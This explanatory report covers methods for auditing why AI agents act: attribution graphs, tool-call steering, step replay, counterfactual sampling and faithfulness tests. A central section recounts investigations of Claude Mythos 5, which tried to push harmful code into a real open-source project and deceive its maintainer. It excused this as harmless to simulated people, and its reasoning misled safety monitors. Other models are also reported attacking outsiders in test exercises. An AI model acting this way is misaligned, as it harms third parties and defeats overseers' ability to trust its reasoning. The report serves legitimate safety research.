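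Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the type of quotation mark recorded in the sparse model and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. If this worked for large models, a shop could keep its existing agent and read the sparse version, but they tried it on only two tasks in a four-layer model.

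### What makes an agent call a tool?

Closing a quotation is far simpler than deciding on a refund. In 2026 several groups used internal interventions to study agents' choices about tools. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model calls a tool or replies in text. The researchers wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" or "discuss", and kept the pairs in which the model called a tool only for the request with a verb like "write".

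Patching Qwen3-8B's state at layer 24, just before the first output token, made the model call the tool on all 200 "discuss" prompts in the test set. The researchers then averaged the difference between the two kinds of prompt to get a single vector, which they added to or subtracted from the model's state.

| Setting | Calls stopped by subtracting the vector | Text replies turned into calls by adding it |
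|---|---|---|
| Coding requests | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database and email requests, with the vector rescaled | 100% | 100% |
| Long telecoms support conversations | 36.7% | 70.0% |

In the support conversations, a random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5 per cent of decisions, so the effect is real. But nearly two thirds of the calls still occurred after the subtraction. Other influences may have sustained those calls, or a vector derived from coding requests may have fitted them poorly. Similar vectors worked in six other models, with varying strength.

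The formatting instructions in the prompt already made a call likely, and the verb "write", the apparent cause, added little. Verbs such as "discuss" activated features that suppressed the call. Switching off the five strongest of these features raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts from zero to 25.5 per cent. Attribution graphs can miss this kind of cause because by default they show only active features. If the refund agent called the payment tool because nothing suppressed the call, the graph would omit the inactive features that could have stopped it.

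In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's internal state over a few requests for each tool, then used the difference between two averages to steer the model from one tool to another. Across eight models, this produced the intended tool for 56 to 78 per cent of tool pairs, but for only 31 to 43 per cent of calls in stored customer-service conversations. Patching only the part of the state that lay along the direction of this difference had 30 to 84 per cent of the effect of patching the whole state. The direction therefore accounts for some of the choice, but they did not find a complete circuit for the rest.

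Gong and colleagues did not study the arguments of a call, and Wu and colleagues tried to control an argument's value but failed. An auditor therefore could not use either study to explain why the agent refunded 80 dollars rather than 120.

Being able to control an action is also weaker evidence of its cause than it seems. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steered models choosing between calling a tool, asking a question, answering and declining. One intervention produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but it made 52 of the 93 already correct decisions it was applied to wrong. If an auditor stops a mistaken refund by adding a vector, this shows that the vector can block refunds, but not that its absence caused the mistake.

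### Could a shop keep such a trace for every action?

The internal record that takes the least computation is a measurement of which tool the model's internal state most resembles. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this took less than a tenth of a millisecond, so an operator could log it for every call. It would add little to an audit, because a separate program given only the request predicted the right tool about as well.

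An attribution graph contains much more, but it explains only one token. For the refund, an auditor would want at least one graph each for the tool's name, the order number and the amount. A full graph takes more computation as the number of active features grows, and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 235 active features per token. The support conversations in Gong and colleagues' tests contained 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, so at Haiku's rate each graph would involve 1.3 to 3.7 million active features. Software can reduce the computation by tracing only the most influential ones.

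Developers must also train the replacement model before they can produce the first graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 9 billion parameters, this takes about 3,844 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. Developers would probably have to repeat at least part of this training whenever they changed the original model.

Reading the graphs used to be another obstacle, because even after pruning they often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group the features. It recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, and they used it to annotate 1,000 other graphs. But automatic labels can't supply what is missing from a graph. If a quarter of graphs are satisfying, an auditor could expect a good account of about one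 of the refund agent's four tool calls.

For a long run, computing these traces on demand is more realistic. A network's activations follow from its weights and input text, so a shop can store the text and the exact model version, and build a graph only for a disputed payment. An outside auditor would also need the weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that makes graphs for popular models with downloadable weights, but a shop that rents a closed model would depend on its supplier for the graphs.

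A graph of the payment also starts from the text the agent had already read, including the results of its own earlier calls. If the agent had looked up a different order, it would have read a different price and might have taken different steps. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents that play games with each other, where researchers who intervene on one decision can miss its wider consequences unless they also regenerate the rest of the game.

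## Can replaying a run show which step caused the outcome?

An auditor can replay a run by restoring it to an earlier step, changing one thing and letting the agent continue. For example, the auditor could change which order the refund agent looked up and see whether it still paid. Unlike a log, a replay can show whether the outcome depended on a particular step. It works on the whole agent, including its tools, and doesn't require access to the network's weights.

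To replay a step, the auditor needs the exact context the model had before it and a way to restore databases and the rest of the environment to their state at that moment. The model must also either give the same output every time it gets the same input or be practical to sample many times.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a replay system called SymTrace for groups of cooperating agents. While the agents work, it records every request to a model or tool, along with the result. A replay then has three stages:

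1. SymTrace restarts the agents on the original task.
2. When an agent makes a request, SymTrace checks that it matches the recorded one in position and content, and returns the recorded result. A mismatch stops the replay.
3. At the step under study, SymTrace makes the change and sends all later requests to the real models and tools.

Luan and colleagues replayed 536 failed runs with the model's randomness turned off. The same failure recurred 68 per cent of the time when they reran a task from the beginning, and 81 per cent of the time when SymTrace restored the early part of the run. Even with feedback on the failed answer, new attempts solved at most 6.9 per cent of the tasks within three tries, so most reruns that avoided the original failure must have failed in some other way.

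### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same text. With hosted models it often doesn't, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

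(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

In the first line, rounding removes each 4 because it is too small. In the second, the sum of the two 4s is large enough to change the result.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to how busy the server is. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how it splits up long sums. This slightly changes the results, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and all later text then builds on that choice. In one of the paper's tests, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same.

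Even when requests are sent one at a time rather than in batches, results can differ depending on whether the server reuses saved work from an earlier prompt, according to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026). The paper also notes that SGLang, a program for running language models, has a deterministic mode, but operators have to switch it on.

Shah found that a model on a local machine exactly reproduced its original run when it handled one request at a time and used the same random seed. For other models, *Causal Agent Replay* reports how often a replay reproduces the original action. It also runs each altered version of the run many times.

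### Redrawing one step at a time

*Causal Agent Replay* offers five interventions. After each one, the agent decides all later steps afresh.

| Intervention | Example with the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Redraw an action | Let the model decide again from the same messages |
| Force an action | Make the agent refuse |
| Replace a tool's result | Report the order's age as 45 days instead of 12 |
| Edit the history | Remove the threat from the ticket |
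| Swap the model | Let a different model take over from this step |

The method for finding the step at fault uses the first intervention, which changes only the randomness. Suppose the agent wrongly refunded a 45-day-old order. It looked up the order, wrote "approve", called the payment tool and emailed the customer. Suppose also that it wrongly approves such orders 30 per cent of the time and always carries out its decisions.

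| Step redrawn | Runs that end in a wrong refund | Change from the actual run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 30% | −70 points |
| 2. Decide | 30% | −70 points |
| 3. Call the payment tool | 100% | 0 |
| 4. Email the customer | 100% | 0 |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision only because redrawing it also redraws the decision. Shah's rule is therefore to name the last step at which redrawing still changes the outcome by a statistically reliable amount, which here is step 2. The agent had already decided before the payment call, though someone reading the log might blame that call.

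The step identified as the cause can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent reverses its decision at the payment step 5 per cent of the time. With 20 reruns, an auditor applying the rule would probably see no reliable effect at that step and would identify the decision as the cause. With 1,000 reruns, the effect would be clear and the auditor would identify the payment call instead, although the mistake still began with the decision.

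Redrawing also doesn't reveal the cause if the agent makes the same mistake every time. If the agent always refunds customers who threaten it, redrawing any step after it has read the ticket will still lead to a refund. The auditor would have to remove the threat from the ticket and replay the run, which tests for the side path directly.

### When two steps share the blame

Suppose a wrong refund happens only if the agent misreads the order's age and a later check misses the error. When redrawn, each step goes wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other. If both are redrawn, the probability of a wrong refund is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the actual run both went wrong, so with both held as they were it is 1. The two steps together therefore account for

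1 − 0.09 = 0.91

The effects of testing one step at a time don't add up to this total. If the check is held at its failure, redrawing the misreading lowers the probability from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Redrawing the check while holding the misreading fixed has the same effect, so the two add up to 1.4, which is too much. If the other step is redrawn instead of held fixed, redrawing each step lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.09, an effect of 0.21, and the two add up to 0.42, which is too little.

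The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, averages over the orders in which the steps could be fixed at what actually happened:

| Order | Added by the misreading | Added by the missed check |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading first | 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 |
| Missed check first | 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 | 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 |

The shares add up to 0.91. On an artificial model with this structure and a third step that made no difference, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about zero. The program estimates the shares from random orders of the steps because the number of combinations doubles with every step. A run of 20 steps has more than a million combinations, and each needs many reruns.

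Shah tested the method for single steps on an artificial model too, and it found the step that Shah had made decisive. These tests show the calculations work when the cause is known. They are weaker evidence about real agents, whose steps depend on each other. Holding a late step fixed while redrawing an early one can produce a run that makes no sense, such as one where the agent refunds an order it never looked up.

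### What would have happened in this run?

Reruns show how an agent behaves on average, for example that it refunds 80 per cent of late orders with a threat and 60 per cent without one. A customer or a court may want to know whether the agent would have made a particular refund without the threat. To answer that, the replay has to use the same random draws as the original run.

One way is to choose each token by adding a random number to the logarithm of its probability and taking the highest total. If the random numbers come from a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, each token still comes up as often as its probability requires. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) saves these numbers and uses them again after changing the prompt. Suppose that in the disputed run the number was 0.1 for "pay" and 0.9 for "refuse":

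| Ticket | Total for "pay" | Total for "refuse" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the threat | ln 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.12 | ln 0.2 + 0.9 = −0.71 | Pay |
| Without the threat | ln 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.41 | ln 0.4 + 0.9 = −0.02 | Refuse |

In this run, the agent would have refused the refund without the threat. If the saved numbers had been 0.5 and 0.2, it would have paid with or without the threat. Across many refunds to customers who made threats, a quarter would have been refused without the threat. That matches the share from Bürger and colleagues' formula, and the saved numbers can also be used to identify those refunds.

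If nobody saved the random numbers, an auditor can infer their likely values from the token the model chose. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes this method. The answer is then usually a probability again, and it describes the actual run only if the model picked its tokens the way the method assumes. Longer texts are also harder to replay, because once the original and altered versions diverge, the saved numbers apply to different sentences. Shah leaves this kind of replay to future work.

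### A placebo for replays

If an auditor changes a step and the run then succeeds, the change may have had nothing to do with it, since the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure this with a placebo. They use a simulated back office for an online shop, in which agents issue refunds, cancel orders, adjust stock and write to customers. The test goes as follows:

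1. A diagnosing model reads a failed run. It knows that the run failed but not why, and it names one step and one replacement action.
2. The software restores the shop by repeating every earlier action, and checks that each result matches the recording byte for byte.
3. It carries out the replacement action and lets the original agent continue, five times.
4. It does the same with the agent's own original action. This is the placebo.

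The score is

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the placebo

In one run, an agent worked out several refunds for late deliveries correctly but sent the customer an email that was missing or incomplete in some required way. The diagnosing models proposed different corrections:

| Proposed correction | Successes out of 5 | Placebo successes out of 5 | Causal repair |
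|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email (seven models) | 5 | 1 | +80 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order (two models) | 3 | 0 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a different order (one model) | 1 | 0 | +20 |
| Step 42: change the amount of a refund (one model) | 0 | 3 | −60 |

Two other models also proposed a new email, which worked four times out of five. The model that changed the refund made things worse, presumably because the original amount was right.

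Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures, chosen because the agents repeated them on most fresh attempts and rarely escaped them when the run was replayed from the first irreversible action. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points. As a placebo, they replayed the agent's own action from a random step, and these runs succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. Without this comparison, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

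The scores don't establish which model diagnoses best. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Haiku 5.5 came last with 32.3 points, but it scored 47.4 when allowed to reason for longer, which would have put it fourth. The test also covers only one simulated shop, and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single small model. Five of the failures were not repaired by any diagnosis, perhaps because they involved several separate mistakes.

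A repair can succeed even if it comes after the step where the problem began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy can fix the run, and so can correcting the amount, so both count as valid repairs. The second repair shows an auditor that the wrong amount caused the failure, but not why the agent chose that amount.

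### Scoring against people's labels

Most tests of failure diagnosis compare a model's answer with a label. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known collection of labelled failures, with 184 from 127 systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition is causal, but three experts assigned the labels by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems. They were initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels and settled those cases by discussion.

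The best method in the original study identified the labelled step in 14.2 per cent of cases. The best published results have since risen to 28 per cent for failures of a hand-built system and 52 per cent for failures of systems designed by software, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026).

Naagarajan and Streif also show that a high score for identifying the step that caused a failure can mean very little. On three sets of failed customer-service runs, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. Canale and Soulis describe this as a result on existing benchmarks, but Naagarajan and Streif built the three sets themselves from tau-bench tasks. On Who&When, the best rule based only on a step's position was right 12 to 16 per cent of the time.

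The last-step rule did so well because of how the labels worked. In most of these failures the agent gave up without doing anything harmful, so the label went to the step where it gave up. Naagarajan and Streif used replay to look for a truly decisive step, meaning the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer achieve the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures had one, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. For the other failures, the question of which step caused the outcome may have no good answer, since the agent could still have succeeded if it had kept going.

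The last-step rule also does badly when scored by replay. Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the last step of every run, and its causal repair fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. They also ranked the 13 models by how often each chose the step that the other models favoured. GPT-6 Astra came first by that measure but eighth by causal repair. Because the differences in repair were not significant, this is only weak evidence that choosing the favoured step and repairing the run are different abilities.

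### Deleting one document

Replay can also test whether an agent used something it read. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied a small language model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. For each document the model had read, they deleted it, kept everything before it and reran the rest. They then compared the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of searches with those of the original run.

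One question was which party a governor of Hawaii belonged to. The first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent needed that name for its next search. An auditor who looked through the log for the document containing the answer would miss this passage.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured the effect of deleting a document 23,322 times. They compared the results with a standard measure of usefulness: how much a document improves the answer of a model that sees only that document and the question. The correlation was −0.026, practically zero. They classed 35.7 per cent of the documents as "bridges", which helped the agent but not the other model. They point out that this share adds little evidence beyond the correlation, because only 3.3 per cent of documents helped the other model at all, so two unrelated measures would have produced almost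 the same share of bridges.

The two measures may also be more closely related than the study found. It compares each altered rerun with the original run, not with an unaltered rerun, so it has no control. Deleting a document slightly improved the final answer on average, which suggests that many of the changes were accidental effects of altering the prompt. Such random changes push a correlation towards zero. The researchers used temperature 0 and identical hardware, but acknowledge that this doesn't make a model's output fully repeatable.

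*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers replaced one of a model's earlier replies in a conversation with "Acknowledged" and regenerated its later replies. They then repeated the tests for 60 of the largest effects twice each at temperature 0. In 17 cases, the runs gave different results for whether the edit had helped, harmed or made no difference. On a smaller set of conversations, they did compare edited replays with unedited ones, and the edits still improved the results on average, so some of the effect was real.

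### Actions that nobody can repeat

If an auditor replayed the refund agent against the shop's real payment service, the customer would get another 80 dollars. Shah therefore excludes tools with real side effects and uses imitation tools, and Canale and Soulis use a simulated shop. SymTrace's guarantee holds only if someone resets or isolates the outside systems.

Recorded results can stand in for the real tools up to the step the auditor changes. After that, the agent may ask for something nobody recorded, such as the details of another order. The shop would then need a working copy of its systems as they were on the day of the original run. Liu and Li (2026) note in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that a text history isn't enough to reconstruct hidden states or outside services that have changed since. If the shop rents its model, the supplier may have updated that too.

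Other people's reactions are even harder to reproduce. Li and colleagues always replayed the user's original messages, so their results don't account for how the user would have responded to a different reply. If the refund agent had refused to pay, the customer might have sent a photograph of the broken lamp, and the agent might then have paid.

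## What did investigators find when they tested an agent's stated reason?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the conditions were unlike ordinary use. During one run, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. It wrote in its reasoning that the people involved were simulated characters. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

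The model said it believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise. AISI's first report left open whether the model went ahead because of that belief or would have gone ahead anyway. Changing the evidence should produce different results in these two cases, so investigators could use replay to test the agent's reason as well as its steps.

### Editing the agent's notes

A long run doesn't fit into the text a model can read at once, so from time to time the software replaces the run's history with a summary, and the agent continues from that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, edited one of these summaries:

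1. They took the summary from the point at which the model was about to submit the harmful code.
2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, or that going on would affect real people.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A second model, with no internet access, made up realistic results for its tool calls.
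5. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether going on would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

Suppose the refund agent writes that it is paying because the order is 12 days old. To test this reason, the auditor changes the age in the agent's notes to 45 days. If the agent, when asked, answers that the rule no longer allows a refund, but still pays when it resumes the task, then the payment doesn't depend on the order's age in the way the reasoning implied.

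Mythos 5 behaved like that. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Its rate of attack didn't change as the researchers added more, and with all 16 it continued in every run. They then added a section telling it not to attack:

P(attack | do(16 clarifications)) ≈ 25/25

P(attack | do(16 clarifications and a prohibition)) ≈ 3/25

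An "attack" here includes preparing or attempting a harmful action against the maintainer, as well as completing one. The samples are small enough that, if the true rate with 16 clarifications were 89 per cent, 25 attacks in 25 runs would still happen about one time in twenty. But the gap between the two results is far too large to be due to chance.

### Was the stated belief a cause?

The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its actions, so the stated belief did not behave like a cause of the attack. The prohibition makes this result more convincing. Adding that one section stopped most of the attacks, so the summary clearly could influence what the model did, which makes it harder to argue that the model had hardly used it.

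It's less clear which part of that section mattered. It forbade the attack, repeated that the people were real, and told the model to undo what it had already done to them. The instructions are more likely to have mattered than the statement that the people were real, since 16 statements of fact had made no difference. The summary still listed the attack among the agent's next steps, so in the three runs that continued, the model was working from contradictory notes. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that limits on a task would normally be in the operator's or user's instructions, where they might have more effect.

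A model's answer to a direct question may also differ from what it represents in the middle of a task, because the question raises the issue of harm, which may not come up otherwise. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model could therefore answer the question correctly even if that answer plays no part in its next action.

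The answers also depend on the apparent audience. In September, when Anthropic assessed an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. This is a reason not to treat the answers as direct evidence of what the model believes.

The experiment therefore shows that evidence about the maintainer had little effect on the attack. Changing the belief directly, if that were possible, might still have made a difference. The experiment also doesn't show how much the word "persona" contributed in the original run, because the researchers had removed such wording from every version, including the one with no clarifications.

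### Arguments that supported only one conclusion

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons for answering no. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. In the most common, found in 90 per cent of responses, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human developers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. In 34 per cent, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable and the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12 per cent, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it had been in use since June 2026.

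All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and arguments for a false conclusion are more likely to be bad. Comparing models is more informative. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the invalid arguments.

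The researchers also repeated their questions after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this change. Claude Opus 5 judged the tool results without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning, and found that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in six and supported a link in one.

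Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depend partly on what would let it complete the task acceptably. If so, the task would cause both the attack and the belief that excuses it, and a log would show the two together even if neither caused the other. The researchers suspect that training rewarded this kind of reasoning when it helped models finish tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm it.

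### The other models

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same test on six other models. Five of them (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never continued. The result depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether the attack would do harm, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

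They also built 100 simulated security exercises in which a model could attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
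| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but if their stated reasons are accurate, removing the obstacles to an attack should make GPT-5.5 attack more often and leave Opus 5.5's attack rate about the same. An auditor would have to run that experiment before relying on those reasons, because they come from the same kind of text that proved unreliable in the incident.

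### Anthropic's own replays

Anthropic, the model's developer, published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, the day AISI released its investigation. The two organisations had shared transcripts and discussed their findings. AISI's researchers edited the facts in the agent's summary, while Anthropic replayed the run from several points and, in one experiment, edited the model's written reasoning, as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) recounts.

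| Investigator | Point in the run | Edit | Attack began or continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | About to submit the code | 16 clarifications | 100% |
| AISI | About to submit the code | 16 clarifications and a prohibition | 12% |
| Anthropic | Early | None | 83% |
| Anthropic | Early | Reasoning notes that real people might be harmed | 13% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late | None | 98% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late | Transcript shows that the developers are real | 95% |

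Anthropic's early replays show that the written reasoning could affect the attack. A note about possible harm prevented most attacks that had not yet begun, but the model had not written that note, and its own reasoning often didn't mention harm.

The late replays are consistent with AISI's result. By the time AISI's researchers took their summary, the model had already acted against the maintainer, and further evidence that the target was real hardly changed what it did next. Anthropic suggests that an attack gains a kind of "momentum" once it is under way. Unlike motivated reasoning, this momentum could keep an attack going without any reasoning about whether the maintainer was real.

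The figures are not enough to determine which explanation is better, because Anthropic's early and late edits differed in content as well as timing. One added a thought about harm, and the other added evidence about the developers. Inserting the same sentence at both points would show whether timing alone makes the difference.

Anthropic's assessment has other limits. A Claude model invented the tool results in the longer replays, other language models classified the outcomes, and the newer models Anthropic tested had to continue from a history that Mythos 5 wrote.

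### Reasons that passed the test, or seemed to

Stated reasons don't always fail this kind of test. The September assessment covered three incidents in depth, all from security exercises that a contractor had accidentally left connected to the internet. Anthropic replayed the runs with altered evidence:

| Model | Stated reason for going on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The environment is simulated | Clearer signs of reality made little difference, but unambiguous evidence stopped it |
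| Opus 4.7 | The target is a real company but part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less frequent |
| An internal research model | The internet it can reach is a replica | It stopped in the original run on realising its mistake, but continued in most replays |

Changing the evidence about authorisation changed Opus 4.7's action, as we would expect if its stated reason caused the action. The reason was a bad one, because the model had hardly checked whether the company was part of the exercise, but for an audit it was still a faithful account of the mistake.

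The internal research model shows why one run isn't enough to establish what caused an agent's action. Replays suggest that the model stopped its attack partly by luck. In the original log, it stopped immediately after discovering that its target was real, which looks like strong evidence that its false belief that the target wasn't real had been driving the attack.

When Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet, it sometimes wrote that its next step would succeed either way. If that was accurate, whether the internet was real did not affect the step. Anthropic also showed individual tool results from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the history of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

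### Models that suspect a test

In the replays, the maintainer was in fact simulated. A model that noticed this would have had a good reason to continue, and its behaviour would reveal little about what it would do to a real person. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident. In 89 per cent of runs of the 100 exercises, Astra stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. In just 9 per cent of AISI's replays of the incident, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues think their main findings about that model hold.

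A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In those exercises, Mythos 5 raised this possibility in 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. AISI's researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) identifies this as the main disagreement between the investigations, since Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. Anthropic has some evidence for that view, having reported in September that adding training on appropriate conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

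### When the reason convinces the auditor

In its first account of the earlier incidents, in July, Anthropic accepted Claude's stated reason. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and regretted drawing firm conclusions about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

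Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new ones that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or reckless behaviour. They would have caught the other two incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitors to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

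## How good are the tests of faithfulness?

Most of the evidence about whether an agent's stated reasons are genuine comes from experiments that change something and observe how the agent responds. Flaws in these experiments can lead an auditor to accept a false reason or reject a true one.

### Counting only the correct answers

Researchers often leave out runs in which the model's original answer was wrong, as Jia and Mu did. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out how this filter changes a faithfulness score.

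Pan and Pan gave models short chains of arithmetic, for which a program can compute the right answer to any version. Suppose a problem sets a = 3 + 4 and b = 2a, then asks for b + 1. The answer is 15. An edited version replaces the first line with a = 10, and a model "complies" if it gives the new answer, 21. A placebo version makes a change that should leave the answer at 15. Pan and Pan used the placebos to check their problems but do not give the models' scores on them.

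The table shows the results for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, on 1,000 problems.

| | Complied with the edit | Did not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |

Over all runs, the model complied 50.7 per cent of the time. Among runs with a correct original answer, the rate is 299/515, or 58.1 per cent, so the filter adds 7.4 points. If C is 1 for a correct original answer and A is 1 for compliance, the gap is always

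Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

which here is 0.0379 / 0.515 ≈ 0.074. The covariance is positive when the model tends to succeed on both versions of a problem or fail on both. The filter makes no difference if the two outcomes are uncorrelated or if every original answer is right.

All four models that made mistakes had a positive gap, though two of the gaps could be due to chance. Differences in the number of editable steps account for 43 per cent of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained.

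The edit changes the problem and leaves the model's written reasoning as it was, so complying takes little more than solving a second, similar problem. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how faithful GLM-5.3's reasoning is. But the formula for the gap holds for any yes-or-no test, and it matters for audits because a shop most needs to explain its mistaken refunds, and a score based only on correct refunds may not apply to them.

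Some experiments need the filter. Jia and Mu, for example, had to start with right answers because they measured how often an error turns a right answer into a wrong one. Pan and Pan recommend counting all runs when possible, and otherwise stating which runs the score covers.

### Disturbing the text

Deleting part of a model's reasoning removes content but also leaves an oddly broken block of text. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) separated these effects using Qwen3-8B as an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides when to speak. The model can make this decision with or without written reasoning. The researchers either cut its reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler of the same length.

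| What the model had before deciding | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| The first half of its reasoning | 27.7% |
| Neutral filler | 40.3% |

Without reasoning, this model speaks almost all the time, including at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should stay silent. Damaging the reasoning pushed it back towards that default, and nearly all the decisions that changed switched to speaking. A researcher who had tried only the cut might have attributed all 27.7 per cent to the missing content.

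Decisions stayed the same 12.6 per cent more often with the first half of the reasoning than with filler, so the content had some influence. The figure measures that influence only roughly, because a long stretch of filler may disturb the model more than a short stretch of real reasoning.

### Removing something the agent can replace

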